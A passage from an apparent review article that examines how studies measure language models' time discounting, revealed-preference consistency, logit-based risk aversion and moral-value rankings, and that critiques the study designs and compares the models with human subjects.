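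The two high R² values are weaker evidence for the hyperbola than they seem. If a subject followed the hyperbola in the table exactly when asked about delays of 1, 6 and 12 months and 5, 10, 25 and 50 years, the best exponential curve would still fit her answers with an R² of about 0.96, largely because both curves start high and end near zero. To show that a model discounts hyperbolically, a study has to fit both formulas and compare them.

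### What would make impatience irrational

Ross and colleagues call the models "much more irrational than rational" in this game, but they also concede that nobody agrees on a rational discount rate, which greatly weakens their conclusion.

The usual argument bases the benchmark on the interest rate a person faces. Someone who can borrow and save at 5 per cent should prefer 1,000 dollars in a year to any immediate sum below 952 dollars, however impatient she is, because she can borrow 952 dollars against the later payment and spend it today. But interest rates differ between people, so the benchmark does too. Someone who pays 25 per cent on a credit card should take any immediate sum above 800 dollars and use it to reduce the debt.

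The risk of not being paid also matters. To justify the hyperbola's $489 for a one-year delay when interest is 5 per cent, a subject would have to put the chance of receiving the money at about 51 per cent. The prompt doesn't guarantee payment, but it gives no reason for such pessimism. Risk can also produce a roughly hyperbolic shape without any inconsistency. If a payer is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to have a 10 per cent chance of vanishing each month, the chance of payment falls by 5 per cent in the first month but by only about 2 per cent in the thirteenth, because a payer who has lasted a year is probably reliable.

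With a 50-year delay, the choice is strange for anyone. A middle-aged person may not live to collect the money, and a language model has no bills to pay in the meantime. The three models were impatient by the standard of ordinary interest rates, but we can't call them irrational because the prompt includes no information about interest rates, inflation or a recipient's needs.

### An interest rate for someone else's money

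Fish and colleagues ask the model to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain its reasoning. The later sums rise in small steps, from $100.10 to $105 for the one-month delay and from $111 to $250 for the five-year delay. They ask each question 20 times and reverse the order of the options in half of the runs.

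A perfectly consistent subject accepts every later sum above a cutoff set by their interest rate and refuses every sum below it. For each candidate rate, Fish and colleagues measure the average gap between this pattern and the model's choices. The rate with the smallest gap is the model's implied interest rate, and one minus that gap is its reliability score. A model that decided every offer by coin toss would score 0.5, so the lowest score in the study, 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, is only halfway between that and a perfect score of 1.

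The 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, had implied discount rates between 3.8 and 11.4 per cent a year. On the same scale, the subject who accepts 920 dollars now instead of 1,000 dollars in a month has a rate of 100 per cent. The table shows six of the models, with a separate rate for each delay.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
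| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come close to exponential discounting at about 5 per cent, which is roughly the standard approach in finance textbooks. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview discount a one-month wait at a much higher annual rate than a longer one. Fish and colleagues suggest that these models may allow for a fixed cost of waiting, and mention hyperbolic discounting as the alternative explanation.

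GPT-4o's discount rates fit a fixed cost of waiting better than they fit a hyperbola. A hyperbola that matches its 12.7 per cent rate at one month predicts 12.4 per cent at six months and 12.0 per cent at a year, because hyperbolic and exponential curves barely differ when the total discount is this small. The observed rates at those two delays are about half that. A 5 per cent rate plus a flat 60 cents for the trouble of waiting predicts 12.1, 6.2, 5.6 and 5.1 per cent for the four delays, which is much closer to the observed rates.

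Gemini 3 Pro Preview also gave reasons other than a discount rate when it took 100 dollars now over 105 in a month, which it did in 1 of 20 runs. It said, among other things, that the payer might default, that the user might forget to claim the money, and that the extra five dollars was not worth the effort of keeping track of the payment. These reasons may not have produced the choice, but they are sensible things to consider when handling another person's money.

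This kind of behaviour counts as inconsistency in the reliability score. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 at each delay separately but 0.84 overall, because no single discount rate fits its choices at all four delays. A low overall score can therefore result from random answers or from an orderly discount curve that a single rate can't fit, and only the separate scores distinguish the two.

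Fish and colleagues also repeated the test on six models with 36 different names for the user. The choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the implied rates, and the names had no significant effect overall. Adding a name is a mild test of robustness because it doesn't change the amounts of money or the task.

### Hyperbolas in larger models, disorder in small ones

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared hyperbolic and exponential discounting. Models chose between 1,000 dollars now and 500 to 30,000 dollars after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, a curve fitted to a model's choices gave the later sum it valued as much as 1,000 dollars now. If that sum is 2,000 dollars, a delayed dollar is worth half an immediate one. For GPT-4o, a hyperbola fit these values closely and an exponential curve did not. Across models from roughly 2023 and 2024, hyperbolic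 fits improved and exponential fits worsened as scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose.

Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future, but the shape alone doesn't show that, because the weight also depends on *k*. With the worked example's *k* of 0.087 per month, a hyperbolic discounter values a future payment less than an investor who discounts at 5 per cent a year does, at every delay up to about 94 years.

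If anything, the hyperbola's clearly better fit suggests that GPT-4o was impatient in this experiment, because the two formulas differ visibly only when the value of money falls steeply with delay. At 6 per cent a year, the rate in Fish and colleagues' five-year questions, they would differ by no more than about one percentage point of value over 60 months, which a study could hardly detect.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found much less order in models' choices. They tested mostly small open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on sums from $6 to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. In some questions, even the earlier payment was two or four weeks away. They modelled the probability of waiting as a function of the delay and the premium, the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the earlier one.

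Under the hyperbolic formula, when the earlier payment is immediate, a discounter is indifferent if the premium equals *k* times the delay, so the required premium should rise with the delay in a straight line from zero. For most of the models, the fitted results did not follow this pattern. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the required premium fell as the delay grew, which corresponds to a negative *k*. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, for which the required premium rose with the delay whether reasoning was on or off, although the amounts differed.

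The choice of questions may partly explain the disorder. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a premium of only about 2.5 per cent is enough to make a 180-day wait worthwhile, and nearly all of the questions offered more, often far more. A model that applied this rate perfectly would almost always choose to wait, so its answers would show very little about how delay affects its choices.

The same problem is worse in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), by Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether instructions can make a model more or less patient. They used sums of about 20 cents and delays of a few weeks. A typical question offered 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Waiting for the extra cent earns an annual return of about 67 per cent, so models with discount rates of 5 per cent and 60 per cent would both wait.

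Instead of choosing a payment for each question, each of the twelve models reported only the number of the question, from 1 to 8, at which it would first switch to the later payment, so it could not contradict itself within one answer. Across repeated answers, Grok-3 and Gemma 3 27B always gave the same number, while the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were scattered, and neither pattern is strong evidence about patience. Mazyaki and colleagues compare the scattered models to random number generators and say the identical answers look rigid rather than thoughtful.

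### Inferring patience from job offers

Outside the laboratory, people reveal their patience through choices such as whether to accept a job offer or wait for a better one. Cook and colleagues give open-weight language models a job-search task based on a model by the economist John McCall, and infer how they discount the future from the offers they accept and reject.

A simple version shows how this works. An unemployed worker gets one wage offer a month. If she accepts, she earns that wage forever. If she rejects it, she earns nothing this month and gets a new offer in the next. Let δ be the discount factor, the share of its value that a payment keeps when it moves one month into the future. A job at wage *w* is then worth *w*/(1 − δ). The best strategy is to accept any offer above a threshold *R*, the reservation wage, at which accepting and continuing to search are equally good:

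$$R = \delta \, E[\max(w, R)]$$

The right-hand side is the discounted average of what she will have next month, either a better offer or another one at her threshold. If all wages between zero and 1,000 dollars are equally likely, a worker with a δ of 0.9 accepts anything above about $627, while a δ of 0.99 raises the threshold to about $868. A researcher who observes the threshold can solve the equation for δ.

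The calculation relies on the strong assumption that the subject has solved the same equation. A model that accepts every above-average offer has a threshold of 500 dollars, for which the equation gives a δ of 0.8. That would imply that the model discounts money by a fifth every month, but it may have no particular attitude to delay. Expectations about future wages and dislike of risk also affect the threshold.

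Cook and colleagues found that choices in the job search were harder to reconcile with stable preferences than those in the dictator game, and more easily disturbed. The job search is a sequential problem that few people could solve in their heads, so even a model with a perfectly steady discount rate would probably produce this result. An advantage of the task over the direct questions is that a model can't answer it by quoting a familiar interest rate.

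### Why the results disagree

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o and reached different results. Mazeika and colleagues found that its choices closely fit a hyperbolic discounting curve. Fish and colleagues found that it gave fairly consistent advice, with a discount rate of 6.7 per cent, while Mazyaki and colleagues found that its answers were close to random. The last two studies used the same version of the model, from November 2024, so the disagreement must come from the study designs.

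| Study | Sums | Delays | Recipient | Inconsistent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | up to $1,000 | 1 month to 50 years | the model | excluded |
| Mazeika and colleagues | $500 to $30,000 | 1 to 60 months | the model | excluded from the main analysis |
| Fish and colleagues | $100 to $250 | 1 month to 5 years | a user | kept, with a reliability score |
| Tak and colleagues | $6 to $85 | up to 180 days | the model | kept |
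| Mazyaki and colleagues | about 20 cents | a few weeks | the model, often in a role | kept |

If waiting has a fixed cost, the measured discount rate depends on the length of the delay and the size of the payment. A dollar of compensation on a 100-dollar payment is an annual rate of about 12 per cent if the wait is one month and 0.2 per cent if it is five years. Sixty cents is three times the value of a 20-cent payment but only 0.06 per cent of a 1,000-dollar payment. People also discount small sums faster than large ones (the magnitude effect), so two human studies with these amounts would also report different rates.

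Who receives the money probably matters too. A model deciding for a user could reasonably answer like a financial adviser, and most of the discount rates in Fish and colleagues' study are close to ordinary interest rates. In the dictator game, several models divided money very differently as advisers than as players. But the studies of delay also differ in their sums, their models and whether the model may reason before it answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the recipient. Running Fish and colleagues' questions twice, once with the user receiving the money and once with the model receiving it, would isolate that effect with little extra work.

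A study's results also depend on which models it excludes. Ross and colleagues dropped six of nine models before fitting a curve, and Mazeika and colleagues left out those without a consistent one, so their findings cover only models whose choices were consistent enough to yield a discount rate. Tak and colleagues kept the inconsistent models in their results. If they had dropped every model whose required payment did not increase with the wait, Qwen3-8B would have been one of the few left, and they would have reported that language models discount delay much as the theory predicts.

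## Testing whether the choices fit any stable utility function

The competence tests that Ross and colleagues used catch some inconsistent answers before anyone fits a formula to them, but each test applies to a single game. Revealed-preference tests are more general because they check whether a utility function of any shape could have produced a set of choices. If none could, there is no point in looking for the best-fitting formula.

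### A contradiction between two shopping baskets

The check compares what a subject bought with what she could have bought instead. Suppose she has 100 points a day to spend on meat and tomatoes. On Monday a unit of meat costs 1 point and a unit of tomatoes costs 2, and she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes.

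| | Cost at Monday's prices | Cost at Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's basket (20 meat, 40 tomatoes) | 100 | 80 |
| Tuesday's basket (40 meat, 20 tomatoes) | 80 | 100 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had 20 points left for more food, so her choice reveals that she prefers Monday's basket. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and also had 20 points left, so that choice reveals the opposite preference. If more food is always better, no utility function fits both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other. Her choices conflict because she bought more of whichever food was more expensive that day. If she had spent 50 points on each food on both days, each day's basket would have cost 125 points on the other day, and her choices would not have conflicted.

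Choices can also conflict across a longer chain, as when she prefers a first basket to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out all such conflicts. It requires that if a chain of choices shows one basket to be at least as good as another, the first was not cheaper than the second on the day she bought the second.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this axiom is all a researcher needs to check. As Andrews explains in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a set of choices satisfies it if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good could have produced them. The proof turns the question into a search for numbers. Each basket needs a utility *u*, and each day needs a positive number *g*, the value of an extra point on that day. For every pair of days *s* and *t*, these must satisfy

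$$u_s - u_t \le g_t \times (\text{cost of basket } s \text{ on day } t - \text{amount spent on day } t)$$

In the example, Tuesday's utility minus Monday's can be at most −20 times Monday's *g*, and Monday's minus Tuesday's can be at most −20 times Tuesday's *g*. Adding these two inequalities would require zero to be at most a negative number, so no such numbers exist.

Andrews points out that when one utility function fits a finite set of choices, many others can too. Passing the test therefore justifies fitting a formula to the choices but doesn't determine which formula to use.

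### How far the budgets must shrink

One slip in 25 choices is enough to break the axiom, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. Afriat's efficiency index does this by reducing every budget by the same proportion when working out what else the subject could have bought. The index is the largest fraction of the true budgets at which all contradictions disappear. In the example, each basket costs 80 points on the other day. With budgets of 80, buying either alternative would leave no points to spare, so the index is 0.80. A subject without contradictions scores 1.

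The index doesn't capture the full size of an inconsistency, because breaking one link is enough to remove a loop. Suppose she had bought 48 units of meat and 4 of tomatoes on Tuesday. That basket would have cost 56 points on Monday, so she would have passed up a saving of 44 points that day instead of 20. The index would still be 0.80, because Monday's basket would still cost 80 points on Tuesday. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the subject's inconsistent choices, but Andrews notes that these can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

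A high score also means little if the budgets gave the subject few chances to make inconsistent choices. Researchers therefore calculate how often a simulated subject who chooses at random would fail the test.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo and its 10,000 budgets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to apply this test to a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each decision, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the decision maker and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The model made 25 decisions per run and completed 100 runs for each pair, for a total of 10,000 decisions. The researchers also recruited 347 people from a representative American sample to do the same tasks.

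The table gives average efficiency indices. The last two columns show the model's scores when Chen and colleagues reworded the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", and when they replaced the free choice with a list of 11 options.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prices reworded | List of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
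| Money for self or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs for each pair of goods contained no contradiction. The test was hard to pass by chance, because 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers contradicted themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than the human subjects, as long as the prices were presented in their original form.

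The fitted utility functions make this consistency less impressive. For all four pairs of goods, the model's fitted function gave the two goods nearly equal weight (0.50 to 0.51 on the first) and raised each quantity to a power of about a half (0.47 to 0.52). A chooser with this function, facing prices of 1 and 2, spends about 67 of the 100 points on the cheaper good. The model seems to have applied that rule whether the choice involved assets, dates, strangers or tomatoes. The human estimates differed much more between tasks. For example, people's weight on their own payment was 0.74, and their exponents ranged from 0.33 to 0.98. A single rule about prices would explain the model's answers without any preferences about strangers or waiting, although Chen and colleagues call its preferences only slightly different from people's.

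Rewording the prices left every budget unchanged, yet the model's scores fell sharply and it almost stopped responding to prices. When dividing money with a stranger, it tended to buy more of whichever payment was more expensive. People's scores also fell in the reworded and listed versions, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar wording makes the model fall back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split. This can't be the whole explanation, because a subject who always spends half her points on each good, or always buys equal quantities, never contradicts herself. A model that sometimes misread which good was cheaper would have both low scores and a weak response to prices.

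Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 hardly affected consistency. Telling the model to answer as, say, an elderly or a college-educated person also had little effect. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models' choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews several later tests of this kind and concludes that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter.

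Two goods are also the easiest case, because any contradiction shows up between some pair of choices. With three or more goods, a contradiction can run through a loop of several choices without appearing in any single pair. Andrews suggests richer tests for this reason, and they cost little to run on a language model.

### Why sampling a token has the form of a random utility model

Budget experiments measure only a model's final choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, instead make the model answer with a single token, "A" or "B", and treat the logits of the two labels as utilities.

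Their argument starts from an exact equivalence. Suppose that a program adds a random number to every logit and picks the token with the highest total. The total for token *i* is $z_i + T\varepsilon_i$, where *z* is the logit, *T* is the temperature and ε is a draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a number below *t* is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Token *i* wins if every other draw $\varepsilon_j$ is below $(z_i - z_j)/T + \varepsilon_i$. Multiplying these chances together and averaging over all values of $\varepsilon_i$ gives

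$$p_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon} \exp\left(-S e^{-\varepsilon}\right) d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{(z_j - z_i)/T}$$

This is the ordinary formula for sampling a token. It is also the random utility model that the economist Daniel McFadden applied to human choices in the 1970s. In that model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the subject picks the option with the highest total. Economists have to infer the fixed part from many choices when they study people, but they can read the logits directly when they study an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

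The equivalence holds for any question, including which city is the capital of France, so it can't show that a logit measures how much a model values something. To draw that conclusion, Buchanan and Foster must also assume that the difference between two logits is κ times the difference in utility between the options, with the same κ in every prompt.

### Estimating risk aversion from one token

Each prompt describes two portfolios by their expected return and their standard deviation, which measures how far the return typically strays from its average. The model has to say which one it prefers for an annual investment. Buchanan and Foster assume the utility function

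$$V = m - \rho\,(m^2 + s^2)$$

where *m* is the expected return, *s* is the standard deviation and $m^2 + s^2$ is the average of the squared return. (They write β for ρ.) A positive ρ means risk aversion, and a ρ of zero means that only the expected return counts.

In their example, option A returns 5 per cent with a deviation of 10 per cent, and option B returns 12 per cent with a deviation of 20 per cent. The mean squared returns are 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125 and 0.12² + 0.20² = 0.0544. B offers 0.07 more return and 0.0419 more squared return, so a subject is indifferent if

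$$\rho = \frac{0.07}{0.0419} \approx 1.67$$

A more risk-averse subject takes A, and a less risk-averse one takes B.

To estimate ρ from logits, Buchanan and Foster show an open-weight model every pair twice, with the portfolios swapped between the labels. Suppose the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 3 in the first version and falls short of it by 1 in the second. Half the difference between the two gaps is 2, which is the part that follows the portfolio. Half their sum is 1, which is a bonus for the label "A" wherever it appears. They keep the first part and fit the equation

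$$\text{logit gap} = \kappa\,(\Delta m - \rho\,\Delta R)$$

where Δ*m* is the difference in expected return and Δ*R* is the difference in mean squared return. Two pairs with different mixes of risk and return would be enough to solve for κ and ρ. They used 680, chosen so that return and risk varied as independently as possible.

Closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 require repeated choices. Buchanan and Foster showed them 400 pairs in both orders, 20 times each, and looked for the values of κ and ρ that make the observed shares of "A" most likely. From choices alone, one can estimate only κ divided by the temperature, but this doesn't affect ρ, which is a ratio of two coefficients.

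All twelve models had estimates of ρ between about 0.3 and 1.1, which indicate risk aversion. The models date from 2024 (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o) to 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6), and none reasoned before answering. Since every estimate is below 1.67, every model should favour the riskier option B in the example, by a margin that depends on κ. Ignoring any bonus for a label, the estimates imply that Gemma 4 31B picks B more than 99.9 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 53 per cent.

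In a less extreme comparison, a portfolio with a deviation of 20 per cent would have to offer a return of about 5.9 per cent to match option A for Qwen3 8B, which has the lowest ρ, and 9.1 per cent for Ministral 3 8B, which has the highest. The formula gives strange results at Ministral's value, because utility peaks at a return of 44 per cent and falls beyond it. Some of the portfolios had deviations of up to 55 per cent, so their unusually high returns could fall in the range where a higher return lowers utility.

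### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster ran six tests to see whether the logits behave like utilities. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Test | Situation | Consistent answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any pair of portfolios | All probability on the permitted labels | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio under both labels | Equal probabilities | 0.00 to 0.84 |
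| Monotonicity | One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | It gets the higher probability | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Three portfolios, compared in pairs | No loop | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | One portfolio improves in steps from worse to better than a fixed one | The model passes through indifference | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A third option, worse than both others, joins a pair | The odds between the first two stay the same | 0.12 to 0.92 |

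The perfect scores for monotonicity are convincing. When one portfolio was better in both respects, the seven open-weight models chose it every time, whichever was presented first. The continuity test is harder to fail, because it counts only paths where the model ranked one end above the fixed portfolio and the other below it.

To measure transitivity, Buchanan and Foster counted only triples in which the first two comparisons imply an answer to the third, so random answers would score about 0.5. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception at 0.857, which they overlook in their text.

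The third option in the last test is worse than both of the others, yet its presence changed the odds between them in every model. The score is 2/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the factor by which the odds change. Gemma 4's average score of 0.12 corresponds to a factor of about 15, enough to turn odds of two to one into thirty to one. Such a change can leave the ranking of the first two options intact, so a user might never notice it. But the instability matters for estimating ρ, which relies on the size of the logit gaps as well as their direction.

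### How much the position of an option is worth

The low scores for reflexivity and independence are hard to compare across models because both depend on the overall size of a model's logit gaps. A model that answered at random would get a perfect score on both. The next table shows this for the open-weight models. Its fifth column divides the logit bonus for the label "A", which always came first, by κ to express it as extra return.

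| Model | κ (logits per point of return) | Reflexivity | Independence | Bonus for first option, in points of return | Trade-offs decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.4 | 4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 2.2 | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 2.9 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 3.6 | 15% |
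| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 3.9 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 4.5 | 14% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best scores on both tests and Gemma 4 the worst. Yet putting an option first affected Llama's choices as much as adding 4.5 percentage points to the option's annual return, while it affected Gemma's as much as subtracting 0.4 points. Llama scores well largely because its choices are close to random. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning experiments support this explanation. When they trained one model to the same ρ but with a κ of 4 instead of 1, its independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

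Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position affected choices between different portfolios, although they write that it matters only when the two are identical and so has no economic consequence. The appendix reports how often a model picked the same label in both orders, which means that position rather than content decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14 per cent of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42 per cent of pairs with equal fitted utility.

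A model can also express indifference by giving the same label whichever option comes first. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and 3,000 dollars, it answered "A" in both orders. At 10,000 dollars it took the money in both orders, and at 1,000 dollars it took the car in both orders. Across many models, utilities fitted to the average of the two orders also predicted new choices better than utilities fitted to one order. Gemma 4's answers fit this reading well, because it nearly always gave the same label when the portfolios were identical, but position rarely decided its answer when they differed.

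### What averaging over orders can hide

Averaging over the two option orders removes a constant bonus for one label, but it can also create a consistent ranking where there was none. Suppose that in one order a model chooses X over Y with probability 0.9, Y over Z with 0.9 and Z over X with 0.6, so its preferences form a loop. With the options swapped, it chooses Y over X with probability 0.6, Z over Y with 0.6 and X over Z with 0.9, which is a loop in the other direction. On average it chooses X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z, each with probability 0.65, which gives a consistent ranking that appears in neither order.

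In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar in moral choices. They asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two wrongs was worse, and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and not hurting people physically. The wrongs came in six levels of severity and each pair was shown in two orders, which gave 12 sets of comparisons for each model, or 60 in all.

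In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers followed a single ranking. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the loops that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least bad when the order was reversed. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels of severity. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all of each model's results, four of the five models had a consistent ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the separate sets.

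The result of 36 out of 60 counts whole sets of principles, whereas the much higher transitivity scores for portfolios count individual triples. Seven principles form 35 triples, and a loop in any one of them makes the whole set fail. A model that handled 98.5 per cent of triples correctly, with independent errors, would pass only about 59 per cent of such sets. Mazeika and colleagues also found few loops when counting by triple. In the largest models of 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of varied outcomes formed a loop, compared with 25 per cent for random answers.

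Wasson and colleagues also test whether a model could have produced its probabilities by drawing a complete ranking at random for each choice. This test bears more directly on treating logits as utilities, because fixed utilities with independent random shocks are a special case of such random rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, so in the other 47 no fixed utilities of that kind could account for the probabilities, at least without an allowance for position. Buchanan and Foster make such an allowance, but they also average over both orders before calculating their transitivity scores, so the scores may overstate how consistent a model is for a user who asks once. The monotonicity result doesn't have this weakness, because the better portfolio won in each order separately.

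### The effect of rewording the question

Buchanan and Foster repeated the portfolio experiment on the open-weight models with two other prompts. One presented the options as a compact list, and the other replaced some words with synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". They also told four models to explain their reasoning before answering. The table shows the resulting estimates of ρ.

| Model | Main wording | Compact list | Synonyms | Reasoning first |
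|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The risk-aversion estimates for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B are fairly stable across wordings. Llama 3.1 8B goes from strongly risk-averse to almost risk-neutral when the same numbers appear in a list, and Ministral, the most cautious model under the main wording, drops to the middle of the group. The headline result that risk aversion varies nearly fourfold between models therefore depends on how the question is worded. The standard errors in the main results are tiny, but they cover only the uncertainty within a single wording.

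Mazeika and colleagues report much more stability. They translated their questions into six other languages, changed the labels and phrasing, introduced typing errors and placed the questions within unrelated computer code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions. But the outcomes being compared ranged from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness. A correlation across such different outcomes stays high even if the utilities of similar ones shift substantially, and the difference between two similar portfolios determines ρ.

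### Whether a logit is a valuation

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still object that a logit is only a propensity to print a label. When asked which of two numbers is larger, a model also produces a large logit gap, which reflects confidence in its answer and not a taste for large numbers. The portfolio logits might likewise reflect a prediction of what a sensible investor would reply. Wasson and colleagues, who use the same kind of data, acknowledge that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption.

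The experiments do rule out the simpler idea that the labels have nothing to do with the options. After Buchanan and Foster averaged out the effect of position, return and risk accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps. But when they drew the pairs at random instead of selecting them for the regression, that share fell to between 48 and 71 per cent, and κ rose in all seven models, by 7 to 47 per cent. The logit gaps are therefore not a fixed multiple of this utility function, as a constant κ would require. The ratio ρ changed by at most 12 per cent, so it depends much less on the choice of pairs than on the wording.

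When a model picks a portfolio with a single token, the money is invested the same way whether the logit reflects a valuation of the portfolio or a prediction of the expected reply. The distinction matters when a researcher uses the estimate to predict behaviour under another prompt. A stable preference should carry over, but a prediction of the expected reply may change with the wording, as seems to have happened with Llama 3.1 8B.

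Restricting answers to one token is a separate problem. Buchanan and Foster fairly describe their estimates as the default a model brings before it reasons, but many people now use these systems with reasoning switched on. Tak and colleagues tested models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that the models complied more often with reasoning than without it. Because models without reasoning often fail even these basic requirements, Tak and colleagues consider it unfounded to use them in economic settings. The near-perfect transitivity scores for portfolios suggest that this conclusion is too broad for simple choices between two pairs of numbers.

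Asking a model to explain itself before choosing does not reliably remove position effects. When Buchanan and Foster tried this on four small open-weight models, the preference for the first label grew in three of them, and in Qwen3 8B it became a stronger preference for the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference for the first label rose from the equivalent of 4.5 percentage points of return to about 14. Models trained to reason did better in Ge and colleagues' gambles, although the order of the options still affects some of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.

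## Comparing models with the human subjects of the original studies

Calling a model human-like requires human data, whereas testing its consistency does not, because contradictory choices count against any subject. It also requires a measure of how close the model comes to people. Ross and colleagues compared fitted parameters with values published for human subjects. Bini and colleagues sorted individual answers into rational, human-like and other. In *A Turing Test* (2023), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, Mei, Xie and colleagues compared whole distributions of choices.

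In some results, models fall between human biases and more rational decisions, which is how Reusens and colleagues sum up the research, but in others they fall outside this range. For example, some models discounted steeply in Ross and colleagues' waiting game and gave away half or more in the dictator game. A model can therefore be further from *homo economicus* without being closer to people, so a study has to measure both distances.

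### Sixteen questions about preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues put sixteen questions from classic psychology experiments to twelve models from 2023 and 2024. They chose a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and a predecessor from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). Each model answered each question 100 times. Six questions concern preferences and ten concern beliefs, and the two kinds have different benchmarks.

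A belief question has a correct answer that follows from the prompt and the laws of probability, whatever the respondent's preferences. In an example from a 1974 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15, and subjects must say which has more days on which over 60 per cent of the babies are boys. The correct answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. It has such days about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the large one. The most common human answer, that the two have about the same number, is wrong.

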